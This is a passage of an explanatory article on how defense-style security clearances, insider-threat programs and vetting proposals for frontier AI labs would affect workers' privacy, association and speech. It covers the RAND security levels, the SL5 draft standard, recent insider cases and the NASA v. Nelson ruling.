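# Privacy and speech rights of AI lab workers under security clearance and insider-threat rules

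## What does it mean to secure an AI lab like a defense program?

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Unless the government requires more, such a company guards its work much as other technology firms do, with passwords, badges and employment contracts. Some officials and researchers propose to go further and protect the labs the way the United States protects the private companies that build its weapons and intelligence systems.

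Securing an AI lab like a defense program affects its workers as much as its computers. The government investigates a worker's past before giving her access to secrets, runs automated checks on her for as long as she has access, and requires her to report trips abroad and close foreign friends. She also signs a secrecy agreement that still binds her after she leaves the job. Defense workers have followed these rules for decades, but few people who build AI at private companies have. The rules affect what workers may keep private, whom they may meet, and what they may tell the public about the systems they work on.

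### What a lab protects

The most obvious asset to protect is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Staff also work every day with unreleased models, which *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on the law and security site Just Security, describes as typically more capable and less constrained than the public versions.

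Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind better AI systems, are harder to lock up than model weights because they sit in code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, found that stolen weights give a thief one working model at once, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief also has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Some of the most valuable insights are also very small. Participants in the study's workshop thought that the attention mechanism, the idea at the core of modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

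Most computer security depends on telling authorized users from strangers. That doesn't protect against an insider threat, the risk that someone with authorized access causes harm with it, on purpose or by mistake. A researcher already has access to the code she works on, and a firewall can't stop her from sharing what she remembers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways an insight could get out. Their twenty experts rated the human ones, such as recruiting an employee or coaxing her into talking, as highly feasible even for weak attackers. These ratings are expert judgments, not counts of real thefts, but they explain why security planners turn their attention from the servers to the staff.

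The RAND study also gives "like a defense program" a fairly definite meaning by describing five levels of protection. The lowest two amount to good corporate security practice, and the third adds a formal insider-threat program. The fourth and fifth, which aim to stop capable states, add isolated facilities, personnel vetting to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Vetting means checking a person's background, finances, contacts and conduct before or during access to sensitive work. The study lets each lab choose a level, and warns that a lab might not reach the top ones without government help.

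### One engineer at a defense contractor

Suppose an engineer joins a company that makes radar for the Air Force, and part of her work involves classified designs. Her employer belongs to the National Industrial Security Program, through which the government shares secrets with private firms. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) supervises most of these firms. In *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, a page from the early 2020s, DCSA counted over a million cleared employees at 12,000 facilities. The program's rules are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which is part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations and is available online in the eCFR.

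The engineer cannot start the clearance process herself. Her employer could not apply for its own eligibility either, because a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor a company, and only for work that needs classified information. Once eligible, the company can put the engineer forward, but the manual forbids it to request clearances for more people than its contracts require or to build up a reserve of cleared staff. An AI lab with no classified work therefore cannot enroll its researchers just to have the government check them.

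She then fills out Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire on matters such as past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, money and drug use. A security officer at the company reviews her answers for completeness. The manual bars him from using them for any other purpose or sharing them within the company. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes the steps that follow. The agency checks her credit, identity, citizenship and any criminal record, and may let her start on a temporary clearance. An investigator then verifies her answers, gathers records and, if the position calls for it, interviews her and people who know her. Some agencies also require a polygraph.

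A government adjudicator weighs the file against national guidelines on matters such as foreign influence and financial trouble. A favorable decision grants a security clearance, which makes a person eligible to receive classified information. A Secret clearance covers information whose release could cause serious damage to national security, and Top Secret covers information that could cause "exceptionally grave" damage. DCSA makes 85 percent of the federal government's clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025). The employer has no say in the decision, and if the clearance is denied, the company must keep her away from classified material and may withdraw the job offer.

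To see a classified document, an engineer with a clearance must also sign a secrecy agreement, and whoever holds the document must judge that she needs it for her task. This last condition, called need-to-know, is the working rule of compartmentalization, the practice of dividing information so that each person sees only what their work requires.

### The secrecy agreement

The agreement, Standard Form 312, is between the engineer and the United States government, not her employer. She signs it before a witness, and the company sends it to the government. If she refuses to sign, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the company to deny her access and report the refusal.

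The government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* reprints the form and the laws behind it. The signer's promise of secrecy lasts for life unless an authorized official releases her in writing. It covers classified information whether spoken or written, marked or unmarked. If she is unsure whether something is classified, she must ask before disclosing it. The government may seek a court order to stop a disclosure, and she assigns the government in advance any money she earns from a forbidden one. Under its terms, the form does not override the statutes that protect whistleblowers.

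Standard Form 312 imposes no general duty to submit writing or speeches for official approval before making them public. People who receive intelligence in specially controlled compartments sign a further agreement that does require this approval, known as prepublication review. Two people with clearances can therefore face quite different restrictions on speech, depending on which agreements they have signed.

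### Life with a clearance

Until recently, the government reinvestigated cleared people every five to ten years. It has moved to continuous vetting, which uses automated, ongoing checks of records about them. Walsh and colleagues list seven kinds of data: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records, and anything else the particular agency checks. *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Smith, 2026) reports that in May 2026 DCSA ended periodic reinvestigations for contractor staff enrolled in continuous vetting. These staff now file a new questionnaire every five years, regardless of clearance level.

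The engineer must also supply information. A 2017 directive from the Director of National Intelligence, who sets vetting policy as the Security Executive Agent, governs what cleared people must report. Before a holiday abroad, she must submit an itinerary and, unless her agency has waived the requirement, get its approval, which it may refuse. She must report any continuing relationship with a foreign national that involves affection, obligation or an exchange of personal information, but not casual public contact. If a journalist seeks classified information from her, she must report that even if she tells the journalist nothing.

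Workers with higher clearances have more to report. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Industry Reporting Desktop Aid* lists nine kinds of event, apart from travel, that a holder of a Secret clearance must report, and eighteen for a holder of a Top Secret clearance. The additions include marriage, a live-in partner, a foreign roommate, a foreign bank account and a vote in a foreign election.

The 2017 directive also requires cleared people to report colleagues for heavy debt, alcohol abuse, crime and mental health problems that might affect their ability to protect secrets. They must also report a colleague's unwillingness to follow rules or cooperate with security requirements, and any activity that raises doubts about whether the colleague should keep her clearance. Much of this is sensible in a weapons plant, but the last two items are broad enough that a supervisor could treat stubborn dissent as an example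 of either.

### The insider-threat program

The contractor must also watch for insider threats itself. President Obama ordered federal agencies to set up insider-threat programs in 2011, and standards issued the next year required them to monitor and audit what users do on classified networks, according to ODNI's *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019). Requirements for contractors have been in force since May 2016. DCSA's *Insider Threat* traces them to the 2013 shooting at the Washington Navy Yard, where a cleared contractor employee killed twelve people.

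*§ 117.7 Procedures* in the eCFR sets out the core duty of a contractor, which is to gather, integrate and report relevant and available information that points to a potential or actual insider threat. DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter* (2026) lists the minimum standards. The company must write a plan and appoint a senior official, who must be a US citizen with a clearance as high as the facility's. It must train every cleared employee before first access and again each year. Program staff take a longer course that includes privacy and civil liberties. The company inspects its own program annually, and DCSA checks compliance.

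In practice, "gather and integrate" means bringing together records that most employers keep apart. When federal investigators look into a worker, the company must, on request, hand over her personnel and supervisory files, along with security, cybersecurity and human-resources records that bear on insider threat. It must also arrange private interviews with employees. It has to report adverse information about cleared staff to the government, even after they have left. The manual bars reports based on rumor or innuendo but sets no standard of proof.

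The manual defines an insider as a cleared contractor employee and limits insider threats to those involving national security or the company's duty to protect classified information. A frontier lab that adopts an "insider-threat program" for its whole staff may use the same name and software without being subject to the rule's definitions, civil liberties training or government inspections.

### Three regimes that people confuse

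An AI researcher who hears that something is "confidential" may be dealing with any of three bodies of rules.

| Regime | Who imposes it | What a breach can cost | Who can review a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company confidentiality | The employer, by contract and workplace policy | The job; a civil suit; prison for theft of trade secrets | Courts or private arbitrators; labor agencies in some disputes |
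| Export controls | The Commerce Department, or the State Department for military items | Fines; up to 20 years in prison for willful breaches | Officials in the same department; courts only narrowly, outside prosecutions |
| Classification | The executive branch; Congress for nuclear weapons data | The clearance and often the job; a civil suit; prison, up to ten years per count under the main leak statute | An appeal inside the government on clearances, with courts rarely re-examining the merits; a jury in a criminal case |

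Company rules bind workers because they agreed to them. A nondisclosure agreement forbids workers from revealing specified information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids them from criticizing the company, even with information that isn't secret. The penalty for breaking these agreements is usually dismissal or a lawsuit, but stealing a trade secret is a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government.

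Export controls apply to technology regardless of who owns it or whether it is classified, and they cover technical information as well as goods. Showing controlled code to a foreign colleague in San Francisco can count as an export to that colleague's country, known as a deemed export. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use two of its commercial models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Just Security, the company suspended access for everyone, including its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the controls on June 30.

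Under the presidential order on classification, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or has had produced for it, and only officials it has designated in writing can make the original decision to classify. A training method that a lab invents with its own money therefore falls outside the order, however dangerous it may be. Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Congress defined "Restricted Data" as all data on the design of atomic weapons, and the government has long interpreted that definition to include private work. No equivalent statute covers AI, so to classify a lab's own research, the government would need a contract with the lab, some other form of control over the work, or a new law.

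The three regimes can apply together, and permission under one does not count as permission under the others. A researcher on a military contract might have to keep a technique confidential for her employer, need a license before explaining it to a Canadian colleague, and risk prison for describing how the Pentagon uses it.

### Why the source of a rule matters

The US Constitution restrains the government but, with few exceptions, not private employers. If a lab chooses on its own to read its employees' work messages, or fires someone over a blog post, the employee has no First or Fourth Amendment claim against it. She may have a claim under a statute, under her contract, or in California under the state constitution's privacy clause, which also binds private parties. If a federal agency takes the same step, the Constitution applies, though the agency may still win. In Britain and the European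 Union, the distinction between public and private employers matters less for privacy because data-protection law covers both.

The hard cases fall in between, where a company acts with the government's backing. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court held that heavy regulation alone does not make a private decision the government's. The government must have coerced the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the law treats it as the government's own. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required private railroads to test workers for drugs after serious accidents and allowed other tests without requiring them. The Court applied the Fourth Amendment to both kinds because the government had removed legal obstacles to the optional tests and made clear that it wanted them. It then upheld the testing as reasonable.

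On this reasoning, the government is clearly acting when DCSA revokes a clearance, and clearly not when a lab runs its own screening program. It is less clear whether a search counts as a government act when a contractor carries it out because part 117 calls for an insider-threat program. The answer would probably depend on how closely the rule dictated that particular search.

Government direction may give the engineer a constitutional argument, but it may also take away a defamation claim. An employee can ordinarily sue a company that defames her. But the manual, relying on a 1967 appeals court decision, *Becker v. Philco*, advises contractors that they may not be liable for defamation over reports the rules require them to make.

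AI labs could end up in this in-between position. A June 2026 presidential memorandum lists personnel vetting among the kinds of help that agencies may offer AI companies. Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive counterintelligence material and give the lab only a recommendation about access. That would keep raw intelligence out of a private company's files, but the lab, rather than the agency, would then decide whether to reject a researcher, and it would do so without seeing the evidence.

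### The interests at stake

Securing a lab this way affects workers' privacy, freedom of association and public speech. Vetting reaches into debts, illnesses and relationships that an employer would otherwise have no reason to know about. Workers lose some freedom of association when they must report friendships and travel or get approval for them. Secrecy agreements limit public speech directly, and there is also a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or contact because they fear the consequences. A researcher who cannot tell which of three regimes covers a fact may well decide to say nothing about it.

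The fourth interest is the ability to report danger, which the worker shares with the public. If she sees a model fail a safety test and her managers ignore it, the people who gain most from her report are outside the lab and may have no other way to find out. For this reason, the law forbids retaliation for some reports, known as protected disclosures. The industrial security manual also lists federal hotlines that contractor employees may use without fear of reprisal to report security irregularities and infractions. That description easily covers an engineer's suspicion that a colleague is leaking secrets, but it may not cover a concern that the product itself is unsafe.

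## Why are such controls proposed for AI labs, and how far have they gone?

People who want to guard AI labs like defense contractors argue that foreign governments want what the labs have and that the labs' own staff can give it to them. The public evidence is mainly one conviction, one pending prosecution and several warnings from people with inside knowledge of the labs.

### The engineer who copied Google's files

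Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said he began stealing files from the company three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him. The files described the hardware and software of the data centers where Google trains large AI models. According to the trial timeline in VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He also founded his own company in China and, prosecutors said, told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he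 downloaded the files to his own computer.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft counts but threw out all seven espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. In the ruling, he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Miller (2026) reported for MLex, a legal news service, that Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing.

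The case shows that an employee with ordinary access could copy secrets for about a year and still have them eight months later. It doesn't show that a government planted or directed Ding. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the jury he never used the files, transferred them or tried to sell them. A background check in 2019 would probably not have stopped him, because prosecutors say the courtship and the thefts both began in 2022. Software that flags bulk copying, or a rule requiring staff to disclose outside business ties, would have had a better chance.

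### The recorder in the conference room

On October 13, 2026, the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who worked as an engineer at OpenAI. The details come from a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Prosecutors say he hid an audio recorder in toilet paper in a conference room that executives used, and searched an internal AI tool for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and for the names of OpenAI officials likely to meet Saudi ministers. According to the same account, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. These are allegations, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

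Even if prosecutors prove all of the allegations, that will not show that anyone stole model weights or research, and contact with a royal does not prove that the Saudi state ordered the recording. The alleged conduct does fit a weakness that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had described in their RAND study, which is that an internal AI tool with broad access can give an employee information that nobody meant her to see. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers drew a similar lesson and called for tighter controls on employee access. Such controls could have limited the document searches, but inspecting the room is a more direct way to find a recorder behind a television than investigating the whole staff.

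### Warnings from OpenAI staff

After OpenAI disclosed the recorder, several former employees told Reuters they were not surprised. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and had taken them to senior leaders and the board. They said the company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some of these employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security."

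OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and does not store model weights in the shared repository. Two of Reuters' sources said the company had begun to change its approach. One said that in August an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

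This testimony concerns risk and doesn't document any theft. The employees complained that each person could see too much, which a company can fix by limiting each person's access to its code, without asking anyone about debts or foreign friends. The warnings came from insiders who wanted more security, and their managers apparently found them easy to ignore.

### How much more is there?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the labs, reports that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen. It adds that many more cases are probably unknown. This is a guess, though a reasonable one, because competent thieves leave few traces.

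Anthropic reported in the filing for its stock-market listing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). This is better evidence for checking identities than for investigating the lives of people whose identities are not in doubt. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, goes further and argues that deceptive remote hiring and the recruitment of insiders by foreign states show that commercial background checks are not enough.

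Contact-reporting rules are meant to reveal relationships that could expose a company to espionage. Supporters can point to a hypothetical case in which a chip maker's chief executive has a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. The rules would help in that case only if they applied to the chief executive.

### From an essay to a plan for the labs

In June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that became the best-known early call for defense-style security at AI labs. He predicted that AI would soon be able to do the work of AI researchers and that the US government would end up running AI development. He thought the labs' security was so weak that they were in effect giving their secrets to China. For staff, he proposed intensive vetting, security clearances, regular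 integrity tests, constant monitoring, less freedom to leak and strict separation between teams. The essay is now mainly of historical interest, but later, more technical documents include nearly every measure he proposed.

A few days earlier, RAND had published one such document, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues defined five security levels by the attacker each should stop. A lab at the lowest level can stop an amateur who spends a few days and up to $1,000. A lab at the highest level could plausibly stop most operations by a thousand experts with a billion dollars and years to work. The report recommended that labs cut the number of people authorized to access the weights and set up insider-threat programs. Under the first measure, most researchers would lose access to some files, which may slow their work but doesn't require anyone to investigate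 them.

### Why protecting ideas is harder on staff

Model weights are stored as a very large file, and a lab can restrict where that file is kept. The 2024 report's second level requires keeping weights on servers and off laptops. A lab can also limit how fast data leaves the building. If the weights fill one terabyte and the only outgoing line carries one megabit per second, copying them out would take about three months of continuous traffic, which gives the lab time to notice. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was using limits of this kind and requiring two people to authorize access to weights.

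A one-page description of a training method would take a fraction of a second to send over the same line, and a researcher who remembers the method takes it with her when she changes jobs. To keep an idea secret, a lab therefore has to control where its people go, whom they talk to and what they publish.

AI labs' algorithmic ideas may well be worth protecting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole a year's worth of insights could do the same work with about a third of the chips.

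Their 2026 framework uses the same five attackers as the 2024 report and sets out what protecting insights against each would require. Six of its 44 routes for theft are new and specific to insights, including risks from former employees, coaxing information out of someone in conversation, and reading over a person's shoulder. Each level adds to the demands that the previous level places on staff.

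| Level | Attacker | Main additions for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 | No new personnel rules |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Security training; exit procedures; sharing only with teams that need the research; protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Ten professionals with up to $1 million, or an insider | Screening of new hires; software that looks for unusual behavior; spot checks; a nondisclosure agreement for each compartment; no personal devices for research |
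| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and state support | Reporting of relationships; strict rules on foreign travel; review of publications and media contact; social media rules; compulsory vacations; remote work only from approved places |
| 5 | A thousand experts with years, up to $1 billion and state support | A clearance or equivalent check for certain insights; no remote work on insights; restrictions on travel; living quarters on site |

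The study's summary lists vetting to government standards under levels 4 and 5 together, but its detailed tables require cleared staff only at level 5. Either way, the biggest change for a researcher probably comes at level 4, when the rules begin to apply outside work. At that level, a lab may also plant slightly false information among its staff to trace a leak, which is called a canary trap.

Whistleblower protection appears at level 2, in the same category as exit procedures and security training. The study treats a safe way to report problems as part of security and introduces it before any screening of new hires. At level 4, the lab reviews what staff publish and tell the media. The two measures can coexist if the reporting route works well enough for staff to raise warnings that the review would stop them from making public.

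Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their RAND framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive." It estimates what protection a lab would need if it wanted to keep a certain insight from a certain attacker, and does not recommend that labs adopt all these measures. A legislator who cited the study as a recommendation to restrict researchers' travel would be misreading it. A lab could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. The experts consulted for the study were divided over the measures that would most harm productivity and company culture. Most on both sides accepted that strong security was needed and that it would be disruptive, but they disagreed about whether protecting a particular secret justified the disruption.

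### A private version of the clearance

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach the fifth level within six months of deciding to do so. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft of the requirements for that level. Its acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, although the draft notes that being listed doesn't mean endorsement.

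Under the draft, a lab assigns every job to one of five tiers, from ordinary corporate access up to custody of the weights. Everyone, even in the lowest tier, fills out a "Private SF-86," modeled on the government questionnaire that a defense engineer completes for her clearance. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. Obligations grow with access:

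- In the two lowest tiers, staff sign a standard nondisclosure agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors them.
- In the third tier, they must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.
- In the fourth, they give notice of travel, and investigators interview them and their references.
- In the fifth, they follow special rules for handling weights and accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

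In some respects the draft goes further than the government's system, which limits clearances to people who need them for a contract and doesn't let the employer decide who gets one. Under the draft, a lab would collect the questionnaire from everyone and judge the answers itself, so the company that decides a researcher's pay and promotion would also have a file on her finances and relationships.

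The draft also adopts a standard federal control for insider-threat programs. Its explanatory text says that human resources records are especially important because some insider crimes follow "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" and conflicts with coworkers. It warns that using these records raises privacy concerns and advises companies to involve lawyers. Still, an employee who complained for years about lax security, as some at OpenAI reportedly did, could be treated as disgruntled under such a program.

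Thiergart and colleagues doubt that their own scheme is strong enough. A private company can use only sources the law allows, and they list as an open question whether vetting without government help could ever stop a top intelligence service. They suggest that labs may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legislation.

### Bringing in the government

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, Nevo proposes that the government provide this help. Federal cybersecurity officials and DCSA, the agency that vets defense contractors, would design a screening process for AI staff with access to sensitive systems. Nevo acknowledges that this may require exceptions to employment law and cites as precedent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets screening rules for workers at private nuclear plants. The plan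 would also speed up clearances for key people in the industry, so that officials could share classified warnings with them, and give staff who receive threats a clear way to reach the government.

Nevo's main argument for public action is economic. A company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its models, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. DePue's remark about velocity suggests that this competitive pressure is real. The argument supports common security rules for all labs, but it doesn't settle whether those rules should mostly govern servers or people. The essay also leaves open whether labs would adopt the tools voluntarily, for a reward or under a legal requirement.

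*AI Security Priorities* adds a practical reason for "clearance-like" mechanisms. Without a way to vet staff, a lab cannot bid on classified contracts or receive classified intelligence about people trying to steal from it. This is a good reason to clear a security team and the engineers on a government project, but a weaker one for clearing everyone else.

These proposals agree on much, partly because they share a source. Sella Nevo led the 2024 RAND report, co-wrote the 2026 one and wrote the Institute for Progress essay, and the SL5 Task Force took its name and its top level from RAND. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies would be. They also rely more on expert judgment than on measured results. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that labs document their vetting as evidence of safety, but acknowledges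 that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, since foreign agents are hard to catch.

### What the government has ordered

None of the documents above binds a lab. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, has legal force, but over federal agencies, not labs. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" shared threat intelligence, joint tests of the companies' defenses, help with personnel vetting, and technical support similar to what defense contractors receive.

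The agencies therefore have to offer partnerships, companies may decline them, and a partnership can satisfy the order without any vetting. In *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*, the law firm Crowell & Moring also reads the effort as voluntary. The memorandum doesn't specify who would run the checks, who would keep the files or how a researcher could contest a mistake. It also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a researcher who lost her job after such a check would have to find another law to rely on.

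A company may have commercial reasons to accept the government's help with vetting. The same departments buy AI models, and the memorandum directs them to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its general policies. Personnel vetting isn't one of those policies, but a lab that hopes to sell to the Pentagon may not want to refuse its help.

Congress has acted through procurement. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directed the Pentagon to develop cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI systems it acquires, addressing risks that include insider threats. Such standards apply to labs through their contracts, so they are mandatory only for companies that want Pentagon business. The export-control letter that Anthropic received in June 2026 was compulsory, but it restricted foreign access to two models and did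 not set up a vetting program.

### What the labs do on their own

The labs have tightened security themselves. Constantin, summarizing a *Financial Times* investigation, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces." A former FBI agent with almost 24 years at the bureau has run its corporate security since August 2025. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff.

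Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. "Strict vetting" could range from a careful check of criminal records to something close to the Private SF-86. The government publishes the guidelines its adjudicators use, so a defense engineer can read them in advance. A lab applicant can't tell from Anthropic's general description what standards she would have to meet.

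Hiring for counterintelligence, which means detecting and stopping foreign spies, gives a rough measure of the change. Ma cites data from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs, compiled by Reuters. Anthropic hired nine people for this work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, so its annual hiring more than tripled in two years. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The figures count new hires, not total staff, and aren't adjusted for the companies' growth. Some of these people presumably track outside hackers and don't investigate colleagues.

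All of these measures are voluntary for the companies, in that no law described here requires them. But once a lab makes vetting or travel notification a condition of access, a researcher who refuses may lose the project or the job, whether or not the government was involved.

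## How deeply may an employer or government look into a worker's life?

What a lab worker may be asked about her debts, drinking or marriage depends mainly on who is asking. A federal agency deciding on a clearance may ask about nearly everything, and courts rarely question how it uses the answers. A private lab in California may ask less, because employment laws bar some of the questions that the government routinely asks.

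### The questions

Standard Form 86, which the defense engineer completed, covers her homes, jobs and relatives. It also covers arrests, civil lawsuits, alcohol counseling, some mental health treatment and misuse of computers, according to ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance FAQs*, a guide from a job board for cleared workers. Many questions go back seven years, some go back ten, and others have no time limit. According to *SF-86 Section 21* (2026), a guide on another job board's blog, the form has five mental health questions, none of them about therapy as such.

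The form comes from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency. Under OPM's instructions, answering is voluntary, but the government cannot finish investigating an applicant who leaves questions blank. Knowingly lying is a felony that carries up to five years in prison. Investigators may also search federal records on the applicant's spouse, live-in partner and immediate family.

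OPM is replacing the form with a new Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, which DCSA began using in April 2026. DCSA collected only a little over 300 questionnaires in the first quarter, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform. ExecutiveGov (2024) reported changes to the questions on mental health, marijuana and foreign connections. The financial questions will go back five years instead of seven, according to ClearanceJobs.

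### The thirteen guidelines

Adjudicators judge the answers under the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD 4. The thirteen guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Each lists facts that may count against a person and facts that may lessen the concern. Adjudicators weigh everything together and must resolve any doubt in favor of national security.

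An engineer who cannot pay her debts raises a concern, because people short of money may break the law to get it. She can answer it by showing that she lost a job or fell ill and has since kept to a repayment plan. Unexplained wealth also counts against an applicant, though a researcher who grew rich on company stock could easily document where the money came from.

Adjudicators may not hold counseling alone against anyone, but they may consider a psychiatric hospital stay, even a voluntary one, or a failure to take prescribed medication. Sexual behavior matters if it is criminal, compulsive or a possible basis for blackmail. Past drug use is often excusable, but a federal statute bars clearances for people who currently use controlled substances unlawfully. The bar covers recreational marijuana use, which is legal under California law but not federal law.

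For researchers who speak out, the guideline on personal conduct could matter most. It covers releasing an employer's proprietary information, breaking a written promise made as a condition of employment, and showing unwillingness to comply with rules. A researcher who broke her nondisclosure agreement to warn the public about a dangerous model might have done all three. The adjudicator must consider her motive and could decide in her favor, but that isn't guaranteed.

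### The risk of keeping the answers

A completed questionnaire may become a permanent record. The 2016 version of the form lists 27 kinds of disclosure OPM may make without the applicant's consent. The recipients include intelligence agencies, insider-threat officials and foreign authorities looking into a possible crime. OPM doesn't notify the applicant beforehand.

In 2015, OPM announced that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million of them had applied for an investigation, and most of the other 1.8 million were applicants' spouses or partners. The hackers also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, who cannot change them. In a related theft, they took the personnel files of 4.2 million current and former federal employees. US officials attributed the thefts to China. Investigators had compiled the background files partly to find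 people whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or blackmail, and such a service could use the files to find the same people.

A lab that collected the "Private SF-86" described in the SL5 Task Force's draft standard would hold a smaller set of similar files on people whom foreign governments already want to recruit. It could lower the risk by deleting the answers after each decision and keeping only the result.

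### What the government may ask

The leading case on what the government may ask workers arose at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in Pasadena, which is rather like an AI lab. NASA owns the laboratory, but the California Institute of Technology runs it and employs its staff. Many had worked there for decades without a government investigation. Then a 2004 presidential directive extended standard background checks to contractors, and the laboratory's managers told staff to complete one by October 2007 or lose their jobs.

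In *National Aeronautics and Space Administration v. Nelson* (2011), 28 employees sued over a question about treatment or counseling for recent drug use, and over a form that invited their references and former landlords to report anything adverse about matters such as their "mental or emotional stability" and "general behavior or conduct." All eight Supreme Court justices who took part ruled for NASA. Six of them assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects an interest in keeping personal information private. They held that, even if it does, the government may ask reasonable employment questions when the Privacy Act limits what it does with the answers. The government does not have to prove that a question is necessary or that no less intrusive one would work. Justices Scalia and Thomas would have held that no such constitutional right exists.

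*Nelson* doesn't settle how deeply the government could investigate workers at an AI lab. The employees in that case held non-sensitive jobs and filled out a much shorter form than Standard Form 86, so the Court did not rule on the longer one. The Court also relied on the government's freedom to manage its own operations. If Congress required background checks at a privately owned lab with no federal contract, the government would be regulating a private business, and the lab's staff could argue that the ruling does not apply.

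The Court's reliance on the Privacy Act also looks less reassuring since the 2015 OPM data breach. The justices had held that the mere possibility of a breach was no reason to strike down the questions. A federal appeals court in Washington later rejected federal employees' claim that the Constitution required OPM to keep their data safe. But it let victims sue under the Privacy Act, and in 2022 the government and a contractor settled for $63 million.

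### The right to answer an accusation

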